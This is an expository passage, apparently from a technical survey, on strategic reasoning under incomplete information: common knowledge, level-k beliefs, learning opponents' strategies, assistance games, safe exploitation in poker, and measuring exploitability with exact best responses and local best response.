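In state two, the computers exchange an average of 100 messages. Both players then know the state, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of levels. They still choose A and get 0, although each would get 2 if they both chose B.

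The confirmations cause the problem. If Lizzi's computer sent one message and Joanna's never replied, the players could agree that Lizzi will choose B in state two and Joanna will choose B if the message arrives. In state two Lizzi would average 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94, so neither player would have reason to deviate. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on the game, finds that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic timing of messages and in some arrangements with more than two players. It may also hold if the players decide whether to communicate.

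The argument works only if each player trusts the other to follow every step. Suppose Lizzi thinks that Joanna would choose B a bit more than a third of the time if Lizzi's last message got lost, and always if it arrived. B is then Lizzi's better choice, and the argument fails. This may be why Dafoe and colleagues suggest that two or three levels of mutual knowledge could be enough for people in practice. They also mention that people may treat eye contact as creating common knowledge.

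Players can find it harder to cooperate when they know more about each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two players will play it ten times. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the second-to-last either, and so on back to the first. As Dafoe and colleagues explain, this reasoning reaches the first round only if the players' knowledge of the game's length has at least as many levels (each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on) as the game has rounds.

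### Cutting the hierarchy at a chosen depth

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a planning problem for one agent who cannot see the full state of the world. Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi extended it to several agents in 2005 with the interactive POMDP, which limits the hierarchy of beliefs about others' beliefs to a depth the designer chooses. A level-0 agent does not model the others as reasoning about anyone. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about which level-0 agent she faces, and plans a best response. A level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 agents, and so on.

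Kuhn poker shows how the cut can affect a strategy. Suppose player two is a level-0 player who folds with a jack, calls with a king, calls with a queen half the time, and never bluffs.

- A level-1 player one never bluffs with a jack, because bluffing pays only if player two calls with fewer than a third of her queens.
- A level-2 player two expects no bluffs and folds every queen.
- A level-3 player one bluffs with every jack.
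- A level-4 player two calls with every queen.

At the next level, player one stops bluffing again, and the cycle continues. Players at every level assume that the opponent reasons exactly one step less, so none of them settles on calling with a third of the queens. This assumption can help against an opponent who stops at a known depth, but it gives no protection against other opponents.

Greater depth also requires much more computation. A player who tracks the probability of one of two types to the nearest 10% can have 11 beliefs. An opponent who assigns probabilities to those beliefs with the same precision can have 184,756 beliefs. At the next level, there are about 10⁴⁶.

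### Planning to find things out

*Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (Krusniak, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the growth of the belief space as an obstacle to interactive POMDPs and takes a different approach. In one of its examples, a pursuing drone starts to the east or west of an evading drone, with equal probability. The evader sees only what is in front of it. A good plan for the evader is to turn briefly to one side, then choose which way to flee based on what it sees. A planner that does not account for future observations has no reason to make this turn.

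To avoid the hierarchy, the planner keeps one probability distribution over the true positions together with everything each player may have seen. At each step, it does the following:

1. It represents the distribution by a sample of possible histories.
2. For every player, it adjusts a strategy that gives an action for each possible series of observations, until none of the strategies improves much.
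3. It feeds its own real observations into its strategy and takes the first action.
4. It moves all the sampled histories forward using the strategies it has just computed.

All players can compute the same distribution because it doesn't depend on what any of them actually saw. This makes the distribution much like a public belief state. In tests with pursuit games and warehouse robots, the planner gathered information and did better than planners that did not consider future observations. The planner is still too slow for real-time use.

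The planner fails if the players find different equilibria, because each then extends the sampled histories using the wrong strategies. Krusniak and colleagues adjust a small share of the samples to fit the planner's real observations. This keeps the planner closer to the truth but makes its model of the opponents less accurate. The method also assumes everyone's costs are public. In principle, unknown preferences could be part of the hidden state, but the players would still have to agree on the initial probabilities.

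In *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?*, Naboulsi (2026) considers two companies bidding to take over a third whose true value neither knows. Before bidding, each can buy several independent, noisy estimates of that value. The higher bidder wins and pays its bid. A company that bids its best estimate will overpay on average, because it is most likely to win when its estimates are too high.

The estimates play the same role as Harsanyi's types, and their combinations multiply in the same way. With six possible values and eight estimates, each bidder has 6⁸, or about 1.68 million, information sets, and the game has about 6 × 10¹⁴ histories, which is too many for exact CFR. Even in auctions with a single estimate, CFR took 2 seconds to reach an exploitability of 0.05 with 2,005 states and about 26 minutes with 365,000.

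Naboulsi scored each bidder by its profit minus its rival's profit so that CFR's zero-sum guarantee would apply. This changes the game, because a bidder can now benefit from hurting its rival. Naboulsi therefore also solved the original game with fictitious play and checked that the bidders could gain less than 0.01 in total by deviating.

In the zero-sum version, a bidder that already owns 40% of the target bids 2.27 on average, compared with 2.03 if it owns none. In the original game, a larger stake makes the bidder richer but barely changes its bid.

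The table shows how many estimates are worth buying in the original game, up to a maximum of five.

| Price of an estimate | If the rival has one | If both companies choose |
|---|---|---|
| Almost free | 5 | 5 |
| Intermediate | 3 to 4 | 2 |
| Above about 0.14 | 1 | 1 |

Competition reduces the best number of estimates because information is worth less against a well-informed rival. A bidder with five estimates earns 0.82 on average against a rival with one, but 0.58 against a rival with five. In all seven versions of the auction that Naboulsi solved for a rival with one estimate, the best number of estimates fell as the price rose. The exact numbers depend on which bids the model allows, so they are not a guide for real takeovers.

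### Can players learn each other's behaviour?

Two players who meet many times might not need to know each other's preferences. Each could start with a broad set of guesses about the other's strategy and update them after every round. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer proved in the early 1990s that such players eventually predict the play accurately and play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, under two conditions. Each player must give some positive probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy, and each must play best responses to their own beliefs.

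A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives the other players' true strategy a positive probability w. The errors in the player's predictions over the whole game, measured by KL divergence, then add up to at most ln(1/w) on average. If w is one in a million, this bound is about 13.8, so large errors must become rare.

The equilibrium these players reach may still be bad. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) notes that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they may cooperate forever or end up defecting forever.

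The condition is also hard to meet. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2012, first appeared in 2001) describes a game in which two players each show heads or tails every day. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they don't. The loser buys the winner an ice cream, a milkshake, a cola or a bag of crisps, depending on which sides the two coins showed. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

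Suppose first that the players care only about today's result. If A's prediction leads her to play tails for certain, a B who predicts well will expect tails and play heads. But then A has mispredicted B. Both can predict well only if at least one of them intends to randomise. A perfectly rational player randomises only if both options are worth exactly the same to her. If B expects heads with probability 0.127, for example, his values u for the four outcomes must satisfy

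0.127 u(buy ice cream) + 0.873 u(eat crisps) = 0.127 u(drink cola) + 0.873 u(buy milkshake)

If nature drew those values from a continuous range, they have zero chance of satisfying this equation. By any day, B can have made only finitely many predictions, so the chance that one of them fits is still zero. So each day at least one player predicts badly.

Foster and Young extended the argument to players who care about the future. Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses all the actions and each payoff has a small random amount added to it. The players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's actions. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and their play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium. *The possible and the impossible in multi agent learning* calls this an uncertainty principle for strategic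 interaction.

This doesn't contradict Kalai and Lehrer, because the players' beliefs contain no grain of truth. For instance, each player may expect the opponent to play heads with some fixed probability, while the opponent actually plays heads for certain on some days and tails for certain on others. John Nachbar argued that in games like this, it is hard to find any plausible set of beliefs that includes the strategies those beliefs lead to.

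The theorem doesn't rule out players' average behaviour approaching equilibrium. This happens when players use fictitious play in matching pennies, even though they keep mispredicting the next move, and CFR relies on averages in a similar way. The theorem also assumes that players always choose the better option, however small the difference, so it doesn't apply to players who randomise when two options are nearly equal.

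*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a large set of strategies that contains a grain of truth. It includes every strategy a computer program can carry out, and the best responses to reasonable beliefs over the set. Such a set would normally lead to contradictions, because a program could predict its own action and then do the opposite. The paper avoids this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

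Players who choose from this set and know the game they are repeating learn to play close to a Nash equilibrium. If they don't know the game, best responses to their beliefs may not be enough, because they may never try the actions that would correct a mistaken belief. Thompson sampling solves this problem by having the player pick one possible world at random according to her beliefs, act for a while as if it were true, and then pick again.

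Foster and Young's theorem still holds, because it allows a continuous range of payoffs, and no prior can give a positive probability to each of uncountably many strategies. Wyeth and colleagues use a countable set of strategies, and their players share the same oracle. A program can approximate this oracle as closely as desired, but cannot determine how close it is at any given time. The result therefore shows that consistent beliefs are possible, but does not provide a practical way to compute them.

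### When players hide what they want

Asking other players what they want may be easier than inferring it, but they need a reason to answer honestly. In the assurance game, suppose one possible type of Column prefers D and wants Row to play D too. Both types of Column then benefit from telling the truth.

Now suppose the second type is a rival who will work on D anyway but gains 0.5 if Row works on C. Both types say they prefer C, so Row learns nothing from the answer. If she thinks Column is equally likely to be either type, she chooses D, and an honest Column gets 0.5 instead of 1.

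A costly signal can solve this problem. Suppose Column can produce a pilot study on C, which lowers her payoff by 0.2 if she is honest and by 0.8 if she is a rival with no expertise in C. Persuading Row is worth 0.5 to either type, so only the honest type produces the study. Row can then trust it, and the honest Column ends up with a payoff of 0.8. Dafoe and colleagues mention a good grade in a difficult course as a standard example of such a signal.

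A player's actions can also reveal her preferences, but what they reveal depends on what she thought she was choosing. Baumann suggests estimating the weight β that another player gives your payoff, where 0 means she ignores it and 1 means she values it as much as her own. Suppose you initially consider all values of β between 0 and 1 equally likely, and she can give up 0.3 of her own payoff to raise yours by 1. She helps if β is above 0.3, so your expected value of β rises from 0.5 to 0.65 if she helps and falls to 0.15 if she refuses.

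But if she thought helping would lower her payoff by 0.9, her refusal shows only that β is below 0.9, and the correct estimate is 0.45. Someone who misses this would treat a fairly cooperative player as selfish and might retaliate. Baumann warns about this kind of mistake but doesn't test the method in experiments. He also points out that cooperation can fail even when all payoffs are public, because the players may disagree about what division is fair.

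### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

In an assistance game, the players have the same payoff but only one of them knows what it is. Usually a person knows the goal and a machine has to help her achieve it. Harsanyi's construction applies directly, with the person's goal as her type. She has no reason to mislead the machine, and she can choose her actions partly to teach it.

In an example from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), Harriet values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot that doesn't know θ sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

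If Harriet ignored the robot, she would make two of whichever item she valued more, and the robot would then make 90 of that item even if she barely preferred it. She would make one of each only if θ were exactly 1/2. If she takes the robot into account, she can make one of each to show it that she values them about equally. Making only paperclips leads to a total value of 92θ, and making one of each leads to 1 + 50 = 51, so she prefers one of each to only paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. By symmetry, she prefers one of each to only staples when θ is above about 0.446.

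The robot's best response fits this plan. When it sees Harriet make one of each item, θ averages 0.5, so making 50 of each is worth 50 and making 90 of either is worth 45. At θ = 0.52, Harriet loses 0.04 by making one of each instead of two of the item she prefers, but the total value of her items and the robot's rises from 47.84 to 51.

Methods that infer a goal by watching someone who ignores the observer miss this gain. The signal works only if Harriet and the robot both expect her to teach, so they face the same coordination problems as teams. If she doesn't know that the robot is learning from her, she will make two paperclips at θ = 0.52, and the robot will then make 90 more.

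The example also assumes that a single number describes what Harriet wants and that she knows that number. Dafoe and colleagues doubt that people can fully express their preferences about broad questions, or are even fully aware of them. If the list of types left out the true goal, the machine could not learn that goal from any amount of observation, the same problem that arises with a prior without a grain of truth.

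## Estimating how an opponent plays and exploiting it without undue risk

An equilibrium strategy is safe in a two-player zero-sum game, but it may win very little from a weak opponent. To win more, a player must predict what the opponent will do and risk losing if the prediction is wrong.

Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors throws rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. The equilibrium strategy, which plays each move a third of the time, averages 0 points per round against this opponent. Always throwing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 points, but it loses 1 point per round if the opponent switches to always throwing scissors. A player can compromise by throwing paper with probability p and otherwise playing the equilibrium strategy. This averages a gain of 0.25p per round if the opponent hasn't switched and a loss of p if they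 have, so it beats the equilibrium strategy on average only if the chance of a switch is below 1 in 5.

*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves how severe this trade-off is in matching pennies, where the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. Suppose a player believes her opponent will show heads. Her missed opportunity is how far her expected payoff falls below that of a best response when the belief is right, and her risk is the same shortfall when the belief is wrong. Equilibrium play makes both equal to 1, while trusting the belief completely gives a missed opportunity of 0 and a risk of 2. No strategy brings the sum of the two below 2.

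### What folded hands hide

A program could estimate a fixed opponent's strategy by counting actions if every card were shown after each hand. But in poker, players who fold usually keep their cards hidden, so the cards that are shown are a biased sample.

Suppose an opponent in Kuhn poker folds every jack to a bet and calls with only 10% of her queens. If player one bets with a king 600 times, the opponent will hold a queen about 300 times and a jack about 300 times. She will call with about 30 of the queens, which player one sees, and fold the other 570 hands without showing them. A program that counts only the cards it has seen will estimate that she always calls with a queen, so it will never bluff, even though bluffing would improve its result by an average of 0.35 chips per jack.

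The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the cards the opponent might have folded. If q and j are her calling rates with the queen and jack, the probability of a fold when player one bets a king is

½(1 − q) + ½(1 − j)

Expectation-maximisation can find the best-fitting rates by alternating between guessing the hidden cards and updating the estimated strategy. If the program starts with both rates at 50%, it divides the 570 folds into 285 queens and 285 jacks. The new estimates are q = 30/(30 + 285) ≈ 9.5% and j = 0. A fold is now slightly more likely to be a jack, so the next division is about 271 queens and 299 jacks, which gives q ≈ 9.98%. Further rounds bring q to 10%.

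A poor estimate can also lead a program to play in a way that keeps it from correcting the estimate. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012; first published in 2005) describes how Vexbot, a poker program that relied on observed frequencies, could wrongly estimate that its opponent always had a winning hand. Vexbot then folded so often that it no longer saw the cards that would have corrected the estimate.

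### Choosing a prior

Southey and colleagues avoided such extreme beliefs by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over the strategies an opponent might use. For Leduc hold'em, they used a separate prior at each information set, which has about the same effect as having already seen every action once. If an opponent has faced a choice between calling and folding twice in the same situation and called both times, her most probable calling rate there is 3/4 instead of 1.

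This doesn't work in full Texas hold'em, where a player almost never meets the same information set twice. The player has to use observations from one situation to predict how the opponent will play in others. Southey and colleagues therefore had an expert describe whole strategies with ten numbers, such as how strong a hand must be to raise and how often a player bluffs compared with equilibrium play.

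In both Leduc and Texas hold'em, the program drew 1,000 strategies from the prior and updated the probability of each after every hand. It could then play a best response to the whole distribution, to the most probable strategy, or to one drawn at random in proportion to its probability. In Leduc, against opponents drawn from the same prior, all three did better than Vexbot's method within 200 hands. The choice of response made little difference because one sampled strategy usually became much more probable than the rest in fewer than 20 hands. In Texas hold'em, the program had a small advantage over Vexbot's method, and only late in the match.

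The dominance of one sample is a weakness. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, gives an example in which the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors equally often and the program has three sampled strategies:

| Sample | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The average of the three candidate strategies is exactly the opponent's strategy. But the program treats them as competing explanations, and the first fits the data slightly better than the others. After 300 rounds with 100 of each throw, the first is about 635 times as probable as the third. The program ends up always throwing scissors and predicts a gain of 0.2 points per round against an opponent who can't be beaten on average.

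Ganzfried's method, FMAP, instead searches all possible strategies for the most probable one. It describes a strategy by the opponent's contributions to reach probabilities. Described this way, the probability being maximized has a single peak, so the search can't get stuck at a worse solution. In a test on Kuhn poker, Ganzfried drew 100 opponents from the prior and had each method play 3,000 hands against each opponent.

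| Method | Average winnings per hand at the end (chips) |
|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 0.576 |
| FMAP | 0.573 |
| Best response to the whole distribution over 10 samples | 0.557 |
| Best response to one sample drawn at random | 0.547 |
| Best response to the most probable sample | 0.537 |
| Best equilibrium strategy for each opponent | 0.173 |

FMAP's winnings came closest to the maximum, but even the crudest model won three times as much as equilibrium play. However, the opponents were very weak and were drawn from the prior that the methods assumed.

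### Estimating strategies in larger games

FMAP has to represent all of the opponent's information sets. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Nguyen, Seo and Wang, 2026) introduced two faster methods. Neither requires knowledge of the opponent's payoffs, so both can also be used in negotiations where those payoffs are private.

The first, SLME, starts with a library of typical strategies, assumes that the opponent picks one at random before each game, and estimates how often she picks each. In Ganzfried's example, it would correctly give each sample a weight of one third. The second, OISR, needs no library and uses expectation-maximisation to estimate the opponent's strategy at the information sets that might have come up in the games observed so far. It leaves the rest at the prior's most probable values.

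Nguyen and colleagues tested both methods in Leduc poker and in two versions of Deal or No Deal, a negotiation over how to divide items. They measured how much a player loses by responding to the estimated strategy instead of the true one. On their scale, 0 is a perfect response and 1 is the result of assuming the opponent acts at random.

| Method | Opponent who uses or mixes library strategies | Opponent unlike any mixture of them |
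|---|---|---|
| SLME | Below 0.07 with 0.1 games per information set, below 0.01 with 1 | About 1 or worse |
| OISR | Below 0.07 with 10 to 100 games per information set | 0.021 to 0.058 with 100 |

Each player in Leduc has 468 information sets, so 0.1 games per information set is 47 hands and 100 games per information set is 46,800. A good library therefore saves a great deal of data, but a bad one is useless no matter how much data there is. OISR was about as accurate as FMAP in the two games where both ran. OISR was 269 times faster on average when the learner acted first and 32 times faster when the learner acted second. In the larger negotiation game, some FMAP runs had not finished after six days.

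These results come from games in which the learner acted at random, which gave it varied information. When the learner had to earn money while learning, OISR averaged 0.49 over 4,680 hands of Leduc against opponents outside the library. Making a random move 10% of the time raised this to 1.4. The proof that the estimates eventually become accurate relies partly on exploration, but over this many hands exploring lost more than it gained.

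### What play cannot reveal

Some parts of an opponent's strategy cannot be learned by observing her play. If player one in Kuhn poker bets every queen, an observer never sees whether she would call a bet after checking a queen. In a negotiation, a buyer might accept an offer only when she values the item highly, or only when she values it little. If both valuations are equally likely and stay private, the seller sees her accept half the time under either strategy and cannot tell which one she is using.

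Nguyen and colleagues call two strategies observationally equivalent if they give every possible observation the same probability, whatever the learner does. Because the learner observes her own payoff, each of her strategies earns the same on average against both, so the same responses are best against both. The seller therefore loses nothing in this negotiation by not knowing which of two such buyers she faces. She could still make mistakes if she used her estimate to infer what the buyer wants or to predict the buyer's behaviour in a different negotiation.

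A gap in the data does more harm when the learner's own play caused it. In Kuhn poker, player one has an equilibrium strategy in which she never opens the betting, so she never learns whether player two folds queens. If player two always does, player one misses an average gain of half a chip each time she holds a jack. Ganzfried points out that repeatedly playing a best response to the current estimate may fail to gather the missing information.

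### Restricted Nash response

A best response exploits the estimated strategy fully, including any errors in the estimate. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured how much this hurts play in limit Texas hold'em. They built models of seven programs, typically from 5 million hands each, and computed a best response to each model. They played each response against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium one.

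The restricted Nash response assumes that the model of the opponent is right with probability c. It adds a hidden chance move at the start of the game. With probability c, the opponent has to follow the model. Otherwise she can play as she likes, knowing that the player is trying to exploit the model. CFR or another equilibrium solver can then solve this altered game.

For the opponent who throws rock half the time, the solution depends on c as follows:

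| Trust in the model (c) | Response | Gain if the model is right | Largest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Equal thirds | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 1/4 | 1 |

The restricted response in the middle row earns twice as much as the simple compromise, which earns only 1/12 when it risks 1/3. The compromise sometimes throws scissors, which loses to this opponent on average. The restricted response throws rock instead, which protects it against scissors.

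Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability wins more against the model. Suppose the response can lose at most ε. The free opponent makes it lose exactly ε, so any other strategy that can lose at most ε does at least as well against that opponent. If such a strategy also won more against the model, it would do better in the altered game overall, and the original response could not have been optimal there.

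The table shows their results for four of the targets, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. They chose c to keep exploitability near 100 in a simplified version of the game.

| Target | Best response: against target | Best response: average over all eight | Restricted response: against target | Restricted response: average over all eight | Near-equilibrium program against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
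| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 | 68 |

The near-equilibrium program averaged 56 over all eight. Restricted responses gave up much of the gain against the two weakest targets, but they no longer lost heavily to the other programs. A program that switched between four restricted responses according to its results beat two unfamiliar competition programs by more than the near-equilibrium program did. The same method did poorly against them when it used four best responses instead.

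A single value of c for the whole game doesn't account for some situations coming up far more often than others. Johanson and Bowling's *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* sets c separately for each information set, so the response can rely on the model more where there is more data.

### Exploiting mistakes beyond the search depth

Recomputing a response to the whole game every time the opponent model changes is impractical in large games. Depth-limited search is faster, but earlier versions assumed that the opponent would play perfectly beyond the search's depth limit, so they could not exploit her later mistakes.

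*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) gives the example of Battleships on a 2 × 2 grid, where each player hides a ship that covers one cell. The opponent always shoots at the top-left cell last, so a player who moves first and hides her ship there can always win. A search that covers only the placement of the ships and then assumes perfect play rates that cell no higher than the others.

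ABD builds the same altered game as a restricted Nash response. Where the search stops, a free opponent chooses from a short list of complete strategies, while an opponent bound to the model keeps following it. ABD estimates the results by playing out sample games. In the 2 × 2 game, it won every time at every search depth. The earlier method scored only 0.25, the value of the game, until its search included three of the opponent's moves.

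In Leduc, Milec and colleagues compared the two methods against four opponents with fixed habits, with full trust in the opponent model. ABD won 2.3, 5, 4.2 and 5 chips per hand, while the earlier method won 1, 5, 1 and 3. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, the results were much closer, with 2.54 for ABD and 2.48 for the earlier method. ABD also found the right corner on a 5 × 5 board, in a game with over 10⁵⁰ possible histories. But it takes the opponent model as given, and its short list of strategies can leave weaknesses. In Leduc, it remained exploitable even when the model was given no weight.

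### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response can lose a little on every hand for as long as the match lasts. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, put a limit on the total instead, by letting a player risk only what she has gained from her opponent's mistakes. She keeps a balance k, which starts at zero and changes after every round:

k ← k + u(σ, a) − v

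Here u(σ, a) is the average result of the player's strategy σ against what the opponent did, and v is the value of the game. In each round, she may use any strategy whose worst-case result is at most k below v. The balance k therefore never becomes negative, and on average she does at least as well over the match as she would with equilibrium play.

Lucky wins don't add to the amount a player can safely risk to exploit an opponent, because good and bad luck cancel out on average. If she took more risk after good luck without having to take less after bad luck, she would average less than the value of the game in the long run. When the opponent's card stays hidden, a cautious player can count only the amount the opponent must have given away whichever card the opponent held.

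Suppose player one in Kuhn poker uses the equilibrium strategy that always bets the king, and player two calls every bet with a jack. This mistake gives player one an extra 1/6 of a chip per hand on average, so after 60 hands she can risk about 10 chips in total. If player two's only mistake is calling too often with a queen, player one's balance stays at zero, because equilibrium play doesn't profit from that mistake. The rule also never permits exploitation in rock-paper-scissors, because playing each move a third of the time earns 0 on average against any opponent.

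For programs that only approximate an equilibrium, *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) replaces v with the worst-case result of the program's approximate strategy. This gives a weaker guarantee but lets the program build up a surplus. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (2021) applies the idea to games with partly shared interests. Its players use their surplus to cooperate, so two of them slowly build trust, while a player facing an adversary never gains enough surplus to start cooperating.

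### Opponents who change and opponents who pretend

One objection is that real opponents change their strategies, whereas Southey and colleagues, Ganzfried, and Nguyen and colleagues all assume a fixed strategy. If the opponent who favours rock starts throwing scissors half the time after 100 rounds, a program that weights all past rounds equally will keep throwing paper for about 50 more rounds and lose half of the 25 points it has won.

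A program that models its opponent could forget old rounds sooner, but its estimates would then be noisier. Even a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each gesture at random with equal probability has a 9% chance of throwing rock at least ten times in 20 rounds. It is better to limit losses in a way that doesn't depend on the model being right.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, built a program on this principle. It starts with an equilibrium strategy and does the following at set points in a match:

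1. It looks for actions that the opponent clearly takes more or less often than in equilibrium, using a statistical test that stays valid however often it checks.
2. It builds a model with the smallest deviations consistent with the data.
3. It computes restricted responses with different levels of trust in the model.
4. It calculates exactly how much a best-responding opponent could win from each, and uses a response only if this is within a fixed budget.

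An error in the model can reduce the program's winnings but can't make it exceed its budget. In Leduc, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, the program won an average of 0.21 above the value of the game late in 800-hand matches against 24 weak opponents. A program that built its models the same way, but played a best response half the time and equilibrium otherwise, won 0.23 but was at times exploitable for 2.04.

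Perfect knowledge of the opponents would have allowed an average gain of 1.17. Most of the shortfall comes from the time it takes to confirm a weakness. Recognising that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires about 1,000 observations of similar situations, while 800 hands provide only tens of them. Against 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and spread over many decisions, the program found an exploitable weakness in one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000.

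The other objection is that an opponent may pretend to be weak. In rock-paper-scissors, against a program that always throws paper, a single throw of scissors wins back the losses from four rounds of favouring rock. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule makes this trick unprofitable on average, because the program never risks more than the opponent has already given away. Favouring rock gives nothing away to a program that plays equal thirds, so the program keeps playing that way.

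Li and Huang tested their program against an opponent who first played badly and then switched to a best response. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand overall, while the same program without a budget lost 1.25. Against an opponent who always knew the program's strategy and played a best response, the program without a budget lost 1.79 chips per hand. With the budget, expected losses never exceeded the calculated limit.

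That budget applies to each hand, so it would allow an average loss of up to 120 chips over 800 hands. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule instead keeps the expected total at or above the value of the game. Li and Huang's exact check takes about 3 milliseconds in Leduc, but it traverses the whole game tree, so their guarantee is limited to games small enough to traverse in full.

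## Testing a finished strategy

In a game as small as Leduc hold'em, a tester can calculate a strategy's worst case exactly. In larger games, testers rely on weaker evidence: a lower bound on what a best response would win, match results, or scores for individual decisions.

### Computing the exact worst case

One pass over the game tree is enough to find a best response, because the tested strategy is fixed and only the responder has choices to make. The program works as follows:

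1. Walk down from the start of the game, multiplying together the probabilities of the chance moves and the tested player's choices. Leave out the responder's own choices.
2. At each ending, multiply the responder's payoff by this product.
3. On the way back up, add the results together at chance moves and at the tested player's decisions. At each of the responder's information sets, add up each action's results over all the situations in the set, then keep the action with the largest total.

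If player one in Kuhn poker chooses every action with probability 1/2, each situation that player two can face has weight 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. The table shows the totals for player two's actions.

| Player two's card | Check after a check | Bet after a check | Fold to a bet | Call a bet | Sum of the two best actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/6 | −1/12 | −1/6 | −1/3 | −1/4 |
| Queen | 0 | 1/12 | −1/6 | 0 | 1/12 |
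| King | 1/6 | 1/4 | −1/6 | 1/3 | 7/12 |

Player two's best response bets every card after a check, folds the jack to a bet and calls with the other two cards. It wins 5/12 of a chip per hand. Before choosing an action, the program must add up its value across all the situations player two can't tell apart. Otherwise, it would choose as if player two could see the hidden card.

Against a player two who chooses at random, player one's best response wins 1/2. The average for the two seats is 11/24, or 0.4583, which matches the figure from Reddi and colleagues. Their figure for random play in Leduc is 2.3736, a second useful check for new code. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives 4.74 for Leduc because it adds the two seats together instead of averaging them. With either method, the tester doesn't need to know the value of the game, because the two players'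 values cancel out.

The software that Rudolph and colleagues wrote for their 7,000-run comparison takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds to test a strategy exactly. The largest of their five games, abrupt Dark Hex, has 29 billion states. To save memory, the software works with each player's sequences of moves and calculates payoffs when it needs them. Timbers and colleagues call the exact calculation "barely" feasible for limit hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. No-limit hold'em, with around 10¹⁶⁰, is far too large for it.

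### Lower bounds for larger games

No opponent can win more on average against a program than a best response to it. A tester can therefore play any legal strategy against the program and use that strategy's average winnings as a lower bound on what a best response would win.

Local best response, or LBR, is a simple strategy for this purpose. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, designed it for no-limit hold'em. It needs access to the tested program's action probabilities, from which it calculates how likely the program is to hold each possible hand. It then values each of its own actions as if both players would check or call for the rest of the hand, unless the program folds at once. If there is no bet to call, betting a chips is worth

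f × pot + (1 − f) × (w × (pot + a) − (1 − w) × a)

where f is the probability that the program folds and w is LBR's chance of winning if it doesn't.

Suppose the pot is 10 chips and LBR would win 16% of the time if nobody bet again, so checking is worth 1.6 chips. If a bet of 10 makes the program fold 60% of the time, and LBR beats 10% of the remaining hands, betting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 10) = 3.2 chips, so LBR bluffs.

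Lisý and Bowling tested programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the University of Alberta's Hyperborean, and Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. They also tested a program that distinguished every hand but allowed for only two bet sizes, the pot and all-in. The table gives LBR's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Program with all hands distinguished |
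|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds only | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750. The three competition programs in the table would lose at least four times that much to the opponent best able to exploit them, although less than 24 separated the top three in their 2016 matches.

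Schmid attributes this weakness to the way such programs translate bet sizes outside their model into ones inside it. That explains the last column, where LBR won only by using bets outside the model. But Hyperborean lost 4,789 even when LBR used only bets from Hyperborean's model, so most of its weakness must come from grouping hands together.

LBR can also miss large weaknesses, so a low score doesn't prove that a strategy is hard to exploit. It won less from Hyperborean and Slumbot when it could bet in every round, because it made large bets too early. Against the program in the last column, LBR lost 536 with pot-sized and all-in bets, while a full best response limited to the same bets won 90. LBR lost more than 350 to DeepStack, and Moravčík and colleagues concluded only that either DeepStack was much less exploitable than earlier programs or finding its weaknesses required a deeper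 search.

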